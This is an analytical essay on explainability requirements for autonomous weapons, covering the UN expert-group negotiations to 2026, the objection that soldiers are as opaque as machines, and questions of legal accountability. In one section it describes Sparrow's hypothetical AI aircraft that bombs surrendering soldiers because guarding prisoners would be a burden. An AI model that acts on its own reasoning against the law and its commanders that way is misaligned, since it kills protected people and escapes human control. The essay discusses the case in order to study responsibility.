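# The human-soldier objection to explainability requirements for autonomous weapons

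## What explainability requirements ask of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who launches it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether such weapons need rules of their own. One recurring proposal is that people should be able to explain a weapon's behaviour, for instance why it struck one vehicle and left another alone. Critics answer that soldiers cannot reliably explain their own target judgments either. Whether this objection succeeds depends a good deal on what the proposals require, and they differ more than the shared word "explainability" suggests.

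The definition depends on what a weapon does, regardless of the technology inside it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that versions of it are used by both the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict. Wood adds that, by this definition, armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons for decades. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, home in on the radio signatures of radar stations. Close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, rely mainly on an object's speed and heading. Most of these weapons contain no artificial intelligence, and an engineer can read off the rule that led to a strike.

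The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has settled on a similar definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he interprets the definition shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. On this interpretation, a manufacturer cannot take a weapon outside the definition by calling its autonomous mode secondary.

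### From sensor data to a target

A weapon's choice of target becomes difficult to explain when a trained neural network makes it. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe networks that can recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds. They also warn against criticising "AI" in general, since one kind of system may have a fault that another lacks. It therefore helps to consider a specific case, such as a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. This one has a camera and a network that sorts vehicles into types.

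The computer receives the camera's image as a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list of numbers *x* into *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights and *b* the constants. Each layer's output is the next layer's input.

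The last layer produces one score for each category that the developers chose, say tank, truck and bus. A final formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing exp(*z*) for each category's score *z* by the sum of those exponentials over all the categories. Scores of 4.1, 2.0 and 0.3 become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If the weapon's software permits an attack at 0.85 or above, the vehicle now counts as a tank and the munition dives. (The 0.87 is only the result of a formula. Whether 87 in 100 such images really show tanks is something that testers have to find out.)

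Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They start from random values, run labelled images through the network, measure how wrong its scores are, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the weights work, at least on images like those in the training set. No single weight stands for "has a turret". The same weights that raise the tank score for one image help to produce the bus score for another, and the effect of each depends on the values of the rest.

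The size of the networks makes this worse. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, observes that networks can have millions and sometimes billions of such parameters, and that a single prediction can take millions of operations. He also identifies a separate problem, the mismatch between this kind of calculation and human understanding. Someone who followed every multiplication from the first pixel to the 0.87 would find only arithmetic, and nothing resembling a reason to believe that the vehicle was a tank.

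This is usually called opacity, meaning that the actual causes of a decision cannot be fully known or stated in terms people understand. Sullivan lists two other sources of opacity, secrecy and the public's lack of technical knowledge. Disclosure could address secrecy, and education could address the lack of knowledge, but neither would help with the mismatch, which remains even for the engineers who built the network and can inspect every weight.

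### Four things called an explanation

Explainability is the degree to which people can be given a usable account of why a system produced an output. "Account" can mean at least four different things, and a weapon can provide one of them but not another.

A causal account of the mechanism identifies what produced the output. For the vehicle classified as a tank, the complete account is the entire calculation, which is accurate in every detail but useless to a commander. A shorter account identifies the features of the image that made the difference, and engineers can test it by altering the image and running the network again. If the tank score hardly changes when they paint out the gun barrel, but drops sharply when they replace the snow behind the vehicle with grass, the network was responding largely to the snow. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced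 the decision.

A statement of reasons gives considerations in favour of a decision. For example, the vehicle has tracks, a turret and a long gun, so it is a tank, and an enemy tank is a lawful target. Gunners and lawyers both explain decisions this way. Sullivan points out that police officers must articulate grounds for an arrest and that judges write opinions to justify their rulings. Developers could make a weapon print such sentences too. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagined one reporting that it had held fire "because too many civilians were in the immediate area". But a justification can be good without describing what caused the decision. Suppose that developers fit the snow-driven network with a module that prints the sentence about tracks and a turret. If the vehicle happens to be a tank, the sentence describes it correctly,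 even though the munition dived because of the snow and not because of any feature the sentence lists.

A post hoc approximation is a simplified account of the decision, made afterwards. Salmanowitz described two forms that already existed in 2018: lists of the factors that most influenced a result, and visual displays that mark the decisive parts of an image. For the tank, the display might be a heat map that highlights the turret. The map simplifies a calculation too large to read, and it may or may not be faithful to that calculation. It also shows only which part of the image influenced the result. Further tests are needed to discover whether the network responded to the turret's shape or to its shadow.

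The last of these is a record of inputs and outputs, often called traceability. Here it would be a log of the camera frame, the time and place, the software version, the three scores, the threshold and the name of the person who activated the munition. The log would not explain why that frame led to 0.87, but it would let investigators run the same frame through the same version again. Without it, they would have little to test. Delegations to the UN group disagreed about what the term covers. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate took traceability to include reconstructing the "decision logic" behind an output, which brings it close to explainability. Utrecht University's representative made the more modest proposal that states keep operational logs good enough to recount and review what a system did.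 This narrower sense is easier to apply because a weapon either has a log or doesn't.

### What the official texts require

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The requirement to explain applies to the weapon's effects, though the wording is easy to misread.

Article 36, an advocacy organisation concerned with weapons law, goes further and proposes a principle of "explicability", which it ties to the "intelligibility of the inner workings of technologies" and takes from civilian law and policy on automated decisions. If this principle became a legal requirement for weapons, it would rule out certain forms of system functioning. It would also give officials something to examine in national weapon reviews, the legal checks that states make on new weapons, and would help courts assign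 responsibility for the use of systems that remained permissible.

Military institutions have used softer language. According to Wood, the US Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons listed explainability among the relevant factors in their development and use. Sullivan quotes a principle of "Explainability and Traceability" from NATO's first AI strategy, under which military AI systems should "be appropriately understandable and transparent". He sees a retreat since then. NATO's revised strategy recommitted the alliance to its principles but set no goals for explainability, and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from November 2023, omitted the term. Its signatories promised instead that methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation would be "transparent and auditable". An auditor could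 learn from these how a network was built without learning why it put the vehicle at 0.87.

None of these documents is a treaty. The ICRC and Article 36 can only recommend, the US policy is an internal department instruction, and NATO's principles and the Political Declaration are political commitments. Only the UN group's process might still lead to binding international rules on this point. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

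*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January 2026 consultation of the Group of Governmental Experts complained that predictability, reliability and traceability were missing from the draft. By July, the draft had a clause requiring all three, along with explainability, "with respect to the operation and functioning" of the weapons, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A separate paragraph prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

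Delegations then disagreed over the clause at the group's last session, which opened on 31 August. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the law of war. Australia could accept the terms with a qualifier such as "adequately", and Singapore and Japan also wanted a qualifier. The United Kingdom asked that a system's "performance, behaviour and outputs" be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. Utrecht University's representative, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, thought that including the substance of the contested terms throughout the text would be more useful than using the terms themselves. The representative argued that the word "understood", elsewhere in the draft, already served much of the purpose of "explainability".

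The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. When in den Bosch presented the group's report the following week, he said that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that the use and "anticipated effects" of these weapons "can be understood", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

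Even that wording is not yet binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the stated understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. The treaty's Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts are to recommend whether it should be binding. In the meantime, the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. So at the end of 2026, no treaty specific to these weapons requires anyone to explain what one of them did, and the text that negotiators will start from does not contain the word "explain".

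### The decision and its effects

The wording that survived in Geneva concerns a weapon's effects, as did the ICRC's 2021 formula. Article 36's explicability requirement concerns the decision itself, as did the deleted clause on "operation and functioning" and the British wording about outputs. NATO's term "understandable" could refer to either.

In practice, a commander can meet a demand about effects largely through testing. Suppose trials in open desert, by daylight, show that the network mistakes one truck in a thousand for a tank. The commander then knows roughly what to expect from it in those conditions and can keep it away from roads that carry civilian trucks, without knowing why it makes the mistake. Wood thinks that users mostly need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and that explanations are chiefly useful to the engineers who design systems and trace their faults.

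Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the UN group in March 2026 that an adequate understanding of effects itself depends on explainability and traceability. The network that responds to snow gives this claim some support. It could pass every trial held in winter and fail in April, and only someone who had looked into the causes of its scores would have foreseen the failure. But this example supports explaining the network's general behaviour before anyone deploys it more strongly than it supports demanding an account of each strike.

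Sullivan argues for the stronger demand. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and he doubts that commanders can do this without knowing what information made it a target or how the system weighed that information. His argument is strong where an officer approves targets that a system recommends. It applies less well to an autonomous weapon, because by definition nobody reviews the weapon's decision before it strikes, so people can read an explanation of that decision only afterwards.

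The parity objection is directed against demands to explain the decision. A soldier who identifies a vehicle as a tank cannot reliably say what caused that judgment either, yet armies still send soldiers to fight. On this view, rejecting a machine for an opacity that everyone tolerates in the person it replaces would be a double standard, because it would hold machines and people to different requirements without a relevant difference between them.

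## The objection that soldiers are as opaque as machines

Molly Kovite's *I, Black Box* (2019) presented this objection to soldiers and defence analysts. Kovite was a senior legal adviser on humanitarian law at the American Red Cross and a major in the US Army's legal reserve, but she wrote in her own name. Her article opens by quoting Liz O'Sullivan, who had quit her job over her company's work on autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan wrote that when people ask why such a weapon killed someone, the complete lack of an answer is morally, legally and practically unacceptable.

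People who make that demand assume that when a soldier fires, those further up the chain (commanders, analysts, political leaders) can find out why and respond accordingly. They think that replacing the soldier with an algorithm would remove this insight and, with it, meaningful control. Kovite thinks they overestimate how much insight there is to lose. On her account, people mostly decide quickly and by instinct, then use slower, conscious reasoning to justify the decision. The result is often confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one judged or acted as one did. She cites experiments in which people readily explained choices they had never made.

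Her best example is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet launch-detection system malfunctioned and reported an American nuclear attack. Petrov decided not to escalate the warning. He later explained that it made no sense for the United States to start a war with only five missiles, and that he did not yet trust the new detection system. The message had also passed its verification checks suspiciously fast, and ground radars had picked up nothing to corroborate it. But he also described "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite thinks this feeling probably drove his decision more than any of these reasons.

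That is a guess, because the feeling may have been Petrov's response to the five missiles and the silent radars, in which case his gut and his reasons were not competing explanations. The uncertainty would have mattered if his superiors had wanted to know how he would treat the next alarm. If the small number of missiles decided the matter, he would presumably have passed on a report of five hundred. But if he acted on a feeling with some other source, neither he nor they could say what he would do. Either way, his reasons were good, and his superiors could learn a good deal from them about what was wrong with the alarm, but the reasons didn't establish why he acted as he did.

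Kovite limits the objection by conceding that people correctly link an influence to their decision when they could notice it and find it plausible that it would affect them. A soldier who fires at a man because the man has raised a rifle meets both conditions. The objection is stronger when soldiers would not think to mention the influence. Kovite believes, for example, that attacks in the previous week helped cause a mistaken American strike in Afghanistan in 2011.

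Kovite still wants machines to explain their decisions. She observes that most drivers have overridden a navigation system and ended up in a traffic jam, because they couldn't tell whether the system had made a mistake or they had. An explanation of the system's choice would help them decide when to trust it. At the time, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a large programme to develop AI that could provide such explanations. Kovite argued that if the programme succeeded, the decisions of explainable machines might become significantly more transparent than human thinking, and so easier to correct. Commanders would then be more likely to get an accurate explanation from a machine than from a soldier. Her comparison is therefore between real soldiers and machines that engineers had yet to build, and she says it is hard to overstate the dangers of hacking, manipulated data and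 badly defined objectives.

### The argument in two premises

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, give the objection its general form. The four authors, from the University of Otago, work in philosophy, computer science and law. They are concerned with civilian decisions, such as whether to grant someone bail, parole or a loan, and they suspect that regulators hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human officials are. Their argument comes down to this:

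1. The kinds of explanation that people cannot get from algorithms, they cannot get from human decision-makers either.
2. Without a relevant difference between the two, it is unfair to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.
3. So regulators should not demand deeper explanations from algorithms than they accept from people.

It will help to call the first statement the opacity premise and the second the parity premise.

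Zerilli and colleagues rely heavily on judges to support the opacity premise, because judges' reasoning is about as constrained by procedure as official reasoning ever is. A review of research on prejudicial publicity found that such publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even though the great majority of both do their utmost to stay impartial. A sentencing judge can state how much weight each statutory factor received, but the brain process that produced those weights stays hidden. Judges who have settled on a fair outcome but have no precedent for it may also search the few precedents that exist until they find a justification.

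The last of these examples is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge who searches for a precedent to support his decision may know why he made it but not write the reason down. He would then be keeping his reason secret, and could disclose it if he were candid. The hidden weighting is better evidence because candour would not reveal it.

The word "opaque" is also imprecise. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A single unknown element is therefore enough. By this definition, a gunner's judgment is opaque to his commander, and usually to the gunner, and a loitering munition's classification is opaque to everyone. But a commander might know most of what led to the gunner's judgment and almost nothing about what produced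 the network's classification, and the definition would still put both in the same class. The objection therefore needs a comparison of degree. Zerilli and colleagues do offer one, maintaining that AI fares little worse than people, and in some respects better. Their evidence shows convincingly that human decisions are opaque, but it is weaker on how opaque they are compared with a particular piece of software.

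Zerilli and colleagues support the parity premise differently, starting from what explanations of action are for. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that one can explain behaviour at three levels: by physics, by the design of the mechanism, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stayed at home on Saturday night because she'd had an expensive week and is saving to buy a house, those reasons explain her behaviour well, and a catalogue of the states of her neurons would be useless. Nobody has ever required an official to give a design-level account of his own brain, yet some proposals for regulating AI treat access to the "innards" of a system as the ideal. A committee of the House of Lords said that regulators must be able to require more transparent systems in certain safety-critical fields, even at the expense of accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues object that the public would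 then get worse decisions for the sake of a kind of transparency that human experts in those fields don't provide.

They would rather have software explain results at Mary's level, which mostly means listing which factors counted and how much. One format they recommend names the change that would have altered the result. A car insurer's program might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. For the munition, the explanation would be something like "without the long gun, the tank score would have stayed below 0.85". Engineers can obtain such statements by querying the system, as in the test with the painted-out gun barrel.

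Zerilli and colleagues add that the required standard should depend on what is at stake in a decision, whoever or whatever makes it. They reject the argument that an algorithm deserves stricter treatment because it can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that the standard should rise for both when a decision affects more people. They also doubt that deciding in committees, where members have to justify themselves to one another, entitles people to a more lenient standard. Groups often accept a justification regardless of its quality. In one well-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier when he gave a reason, even if it was only that he had to make copies.

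Zerilli and colleagues accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines could become far better than people at a task, since there would be little point in adopting them otherwise. They thought this exception did not apply to transparency, because as far as they knew nobody writing on explainable AI had argued that algorithms could become more transparent than people. Their article first appeared online in September 2018, and ten months later Kovite argued exactly that. If she is right about what explainable machines could achieve, her conclusion undermines the parity premise, because machines would differ from people in a way that justifies asking more of them. Her argument and theirs both hold that people are opaque, but anyone who wants to use both has to explain why machines with the greater potential for transparency should be held only to the human level. In *Algorithmic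 and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh reject the parity premise for different reasons and defend higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

Applying the argument to a battlefield rather than a parole board also takes some care. Zerilli and colleagues value explanations partly because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. A person killed in a strike cannot appeal, so an explanation must serve someone else, such as an investigator, a commander or a bereaved family. They mention lethal autonomous weapons only to exclude them, as tools deliberately designed to harm groups of people, from their assumption that software generally carries less built-in bias than people do. Their principle about stakes still applies, but it may not help the objector much. They say that an office-holder with authority to deploy armed forces should face a higher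 degree of transparency than someone whose decisions have no such consequences. By that reasoning, a decision to kill should meet the strictest standard of transparency, whether a soldier or a machine makes it.

### The idealised soldier

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, claims that critics compare these weapons with a soldier who does not exist. This imagined soldier normally perceives the world accurately, understands it rationally, sets his emotions aside and reliably turns thought into action.

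Heller tests the picture on a case from Human Rights Watch, in which children run about with toy guns while their frightened mother looks on. The organisation argued that a human soldier could identify with the mother's fear and recognise the game. Heller replies that the soldier would have to read the mother's expression as fear rather than anger, see that the children are playing, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. A soldier in perfect conditions might manage it. Heller then supposes that the boys are fifteen and that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has just seen a friend die, and has fighting all round him.

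Much of Heller's article documents how such conditions affect people, starting with the many forms of bias. In one set of experiments, Patriot air defence operators who saw mixed signals about whether an aircraft was friendly made more mistakes when the misleading signal came early, because they stuck to their first impression. Students holding a gun were more likely to see guns in the hands of others. Fatigue affects moral judgment as well as reaction time. In a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people who could not be positively identified as combatants. Soldiers under time pressure work faster but less accurately. Angry people pay less attention to their surroundings and are more likely to ignore new information, and angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit or kick non-combatants.

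Heller finds little evidence that better training reduces these biases. The US Army looked at techniques such as making soldiers consider the opposite of what they are about to do. It concluded that these replace intuition with analysis, which takes time that people in combat may not have. Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In a realistic simulation of air defence at sea, experienced tactical officers showed the same biases as trainees.

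This is a strong case against the ideal soldier, but most of it concerns whether soldiers get the answer right, while the parity objection concerns whether they can explain it. A soldier can do one without the other. An exhausted gunner who destroys the wrong truck may be able to say truthfully that he mistook a pipe on its roof for a gun barrel. Another gunner may be right every time and have no idea how he does it. Some of the biases affect both accuracy and explanation. Asked why he fired, a Patriot operator who had fixed on an early signal would probably describe the aircraft's behaviour and not think to mention the order in which the signals arrived.

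A version of Heller's own complaint also applies to him, because he compares real soldiers, with their recorded failings, to machines whose abilities are partly predicted. He allows that some situations, including the one with the toy guns, call for human understanding, and that machines will struggle to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in some environments. Yet he considers it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

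His practical proposal depends less on the forecast. Following the engineer M. L. Cummings, he would replace human control during an attack with human certification before it. People would select a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They would have time to think, away from the noise, fear and exhaustion of battle. Certifiers need evidence that a weapon is reliable, but not an account of each later strike.

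### Three conclusions from the same comparison

Someone who points out that soldiers are opaque too may be arguing that autonomous weapons need no explanation, that they need no more explanation than a soldier gives, or that explanation matters less than performance. People easily confuse these conclusions, though they rest on different premises.

The argument that weapons need no explanation at all requires another premise besides opacity and parity, namely that armies require no explanations from soldiers or would be right not to. Armies do require them, since they question soldiers after mistaken attacks. Confabulation doesn't show that they would be right to stop. If people often give false accounts of why they acted, their accounts are poor evidence of the causes, but someone may still need to know those causes.

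Armies could also treat soldiers and machines equally by demanding more explanation from soldiers instead of less from machines. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects even when the decision is excellent, whether a person or a machine made it. A demand for transparency on this ground covers both, so it involves no double standard. The article agrees with Zerilli and colleagues that the demand must have limits. A hiring committee, for example, can explain that a candidate's references were unconvincing without describing its members' neural activity. Moreover, armies tolerate the opacity of soldiers because they have never been able to recruit people with more transparent brains. They can choose between weapons, so this tolerance does not automatically extend to a weapon that could have been designed differently.

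Kovite does not hold this extreme position, and neither do Zerilli and colleagues, who explicitly favour some kind of legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Their argument leads to the second conclusion, that a weapon need not provide a fuller explanation than a soldier would. This conclusion requires the opacity premise, the parity premise and the claim that a soldier's explanation is good enough for its purpose. *Deep opacity and AI* describes the aim in similar terms, as "justification to an extent" rather than full transparency. If the argument works, it counts against a rule like Article 36's, which would cover a system's inner workings. It does not count against a rule about foreseeable effects, and it might not count against the British wording about explaining a system's outputs.

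It is difficult to say what a soldier's explanation consists of. If a plausible statement of reasons is enough, the network that responds to snow will pass once developers attach a module that prints a sentence about tracks and a turret. It would match the soldier who confabulates, but Kovite would regard it as a failure because engineers would have copied into the machine the fault she finds in people. Zerilli and colleagues instead recommend explanations that come from querying the system, which are at least attempts to identify what affected the score. This requires the machine's explanation to reflect the causes of its decision, which the soldier's may not do, so it already demands more than strict parity. Taking confabulation more seriously therefore makes the soldier a worse guide to what an explanation should be.

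The claim that performance matters more than explanation avoids this problem because it does not need the opacity premise. Even if soldiers could report every cause of their judgments perfectly, a commander might reasonably prefer a weapon that hit fewer civilians but gave no explanations. The claim does need evidence that the weapon performs better in the conditions where people will use it, and a judgment that this gain outweighs the loss of explanation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a civilian version of the argument from a team of researchers, who warn that society may lose out if it holds inscrutable but more accurate algorithms to stricter standards of transparency than less accurate people. The magazine accepts this, but notes that a lot depends on the words "more accurate".

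For weapons, reasonably good evidence exists only about human error. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* reports that friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in Operation Desert Storm and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured fighting vehicles lost. It also considers a civilian truck loaded with building supplies and parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, a soldier or a machine must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies rather than ammunition. Soldiers can fail at each step because they are stressed, distracted or expecting to meet an enemy. Trabucco and Heller think that machines might eventually do better, but they say that nobody can settle the question without research that systematically compares the two, task by task, and that no such comparison existed when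 they wrote. For the loitering munition, researchers would have to test gunners on the same trucks, in the same desert and light, and count their mistakes. Without the gunners' error rate, a commander cannot tell from the network's one error in a thousand whether to prefer the network or the gunners.

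## The reply that a soldier can be held to account

Some critics of autonomous weapons would still object even if the network made fewer mistakes than the gunners, because a gunner can be held to account for his mistakes. His superiors can question him, and a court can try and imprison him, even if everything he says about his reasons is a confabulation. Nobody can do any of this to a loitering munition. If this difference is relevant, the parity premise is false, and armies may treat the two differently without applying a double standard.

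In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an unmanned aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft acts with full knowledge of the situation, not because of a targeting error, and it has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would immediately be charged with a war crime. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can properly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect that combatants owe their enemies, and adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

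Sparrow then considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever deploys it. And if the machine learns from experience, they can no more answer for its choices than parents can for children who have left their care. The commanding officer accepted a risk when he sent the machine out, as he does when he orders artillery fire that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish him for choices he did not control. As for the machine, Sparrow thinks that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would oblige us to compensate it if it later proved innocent, and he doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. Zac Cogley, in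 *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and regards Sparrow's version as the most fully developed.

Sparrow's aircraft, however, has internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and it revises them as it goes, while the loitering munition has a list of weights and a threshold of 0.85. Sparrow says the autonomous weapons of his day were still analogous to long-range weapons that may go astray, and he is content to hold the commanding officer responsible for those. He also makes an exception for accidents, since a weapon breaks his principle only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills. His argument may therefore not apply to the munition.

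Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible but think he overlooked a candidate. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers the worry about unfairness, because that person has agreed to the arrangement, but it is less clear that agreeing makes them guilty. A general who resigns over the bombing of the surrendering column has lost his post, but he has not done what the pilot in the comparison did.

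*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives the legal version of the reply. Punishment is supposed to deter the offender and others like him, and to show victims that the community condemns what happened to them. A machine does not fear condemnation and would not notice its punishment. The report argues that the people around the machine would usually escape punishment too, and calls for a ban on these weapons partly for that reason.

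### Answerability, liability and punishment

Holding a soldier to account can mean several things. Answerability means that others can question the soldier's conduct and judge the answers. Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of a harm, such as being convicted or having to pay compensation. Punishment is hardship that an authority deliberately imposes for an offence. These differ in how much they depend on a faithful explanation.

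Whether a soldier's opacity undermines his answerability depends on what the questioner wants to know. Suppose a board of inquiry asks a gunner why he fired, and he says that the vehicle had tracks and a turret and stood where enemy tanks had been operating. The board can check each claim against the video. If they are all true, the shot was justified on the information he had, whatever went on in his head. But Sparrow's grieving relatives want to know the gunner's real reasons, and a confabulated answer would mislead them. It would also mislead an army that wanted to prevent the next mistake. For these purposes an answer is only as useful as it is accurate, so the evidence that soldiers are opaque counts fully against the reply.

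Some forms of liability require no explanation whatever. If a state had to pay compensation whenever its weapons killed a civilian, the family would have to prove the death and whose weapon caused it. Criminal liability is more demanding, because the judges must establish the defendant's state of mind. Even so, they have to find out *what* the gunner believed when he fired, and they can often leave open *why* he believed it. A man who thought he saw a tank can usually say so truthfully, even if he is wrong about which features convinced him. The court can also compare his word with the radio traffic and the briefing he received. (This is not a complete answer to the objection. In the experiments that Kovite cites, people defended choices they had never made, so they could be wrong about the "what" as well.)

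Punishment requires a conviction and someone who can suffer, but it doesn't require any further explanation of what caused the act. As a deterrent, the threat of prison may make a gunner check again before he fires, but it will do little to help him resist an influence he doesn't notice, such as the misleading early signal that the Patriot operators fixed on. Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest in the cases where soldiers are most likely to confabulate.

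The reply identifies a real difference between a soldier and a munition, but explainability would not remove it. Even a munition that explained every strike perfectly could not be punished. The reply most directly supports a rule that some person must always be responsible, which states already accept. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. Anyone who uses the reply to argue for explainability must also show that, without explanations, nobody could identify the responsible person or prove the case against him. Whether that is true depends on the details of criminal law.

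### The ambulance and the tank

Heller discusses a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. Lawyers divide a crime into an act, the *actus reus*, and a mental state, the *mens rea*. The soldier committed the act, since he attacked a protected vehicle.

The soldier lacked the mental state required for a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge is a high threshold because the defendant must have been aware that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Customary international law sometimes also accepts recklessness, which means going ahead while aware that the criminal result could follow. The soldier meant to destroy a tank, and it did not cross his mind that he might be destroying an ambulance. Because of this mistake of fact, no court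 can convict him of a war crime.

On Heller's reading, if the soldier honestly believed that the vehicle was a tank, his mistake is not a war crime, even if he was grossly negligent and overlooked a metre-wide red cross in broad daylight. Heller says the same of a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters, and of a soldier who kills a small child because he thinks the child's stuffed animal is a grenade. The worse the mistake, however, the harder judges may find it to believe that it was honest.

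Prosecutors might then turn to the soldier's commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military superior is criminally liable if he knew or should have known that people under his effective control were committing crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. He can be liable even if he never gave an unlawful order. But the doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and this soldier did not. The commander is therefore not criminally liable either, although the army may still discipline either man for carelessness.

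A loitering munition in the soldier's place could carry out the same attack. Its network gives the ambulance, which is standing in snow, a score of 0.87 for "tank", and the munition dives. The munition has no mental state, and international courts try only human beings, so prosecutors have to look at the people involved with it.

Prosecutors would probably begin with the officer who activated the munition. *Warfare* (2026) suggests that whoever decided to use such a weapon may be a better candidate for culpability than the weapon itself, which seems right as a guide to whom prosecutors should investigate. To convict him, they would still have to prove his state of mind. If he sent the munition out to hit ambulances, or knew that it was virtually certain to hit one, he is guilty. If he knew only that it might, a court applying customary law could perhaps convict him of acting recklessly. If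 the munition had done well in testing and nothing had warned him, he is in the same position as the honest soldier.

The engineers may have known more. Heller describes an autonomous weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer had no idea that it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. By the same reasoning, an engineer who had seen the network respond to snow and kept quiet about it could be liable for the ambulance. (Aiding normally presupposes that somebody else committed a crime, so prosecutors might need another legal theory if the officer was innocent.)

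Nearly all scholars on both sides agree that command responsibility does not apply between an officer and a munition. Human Rights Watch explains that the munition commits no crime, it may give its commander no warning, nobody can punish it, and he may be unable to stop it once it is flying. The doctrine still applies between the officer and the people who operate the munition, if one of them has committed a crime. Critics worry that prosecutors will never work out which of many programmers, testers and operators was to blame. Heller replies that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of Naser Orić, did not require prosecutors to name the perpetrators, so long as they could show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control.

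If the munition strikes a second ambulance after the officer sends it to the same kind of place again, he can hardly plead ignorance, because the first strike showed him what it can do. Human Rights Watch asks whether an error by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming. For this munition it should, since every copy with the same software has the same weights.

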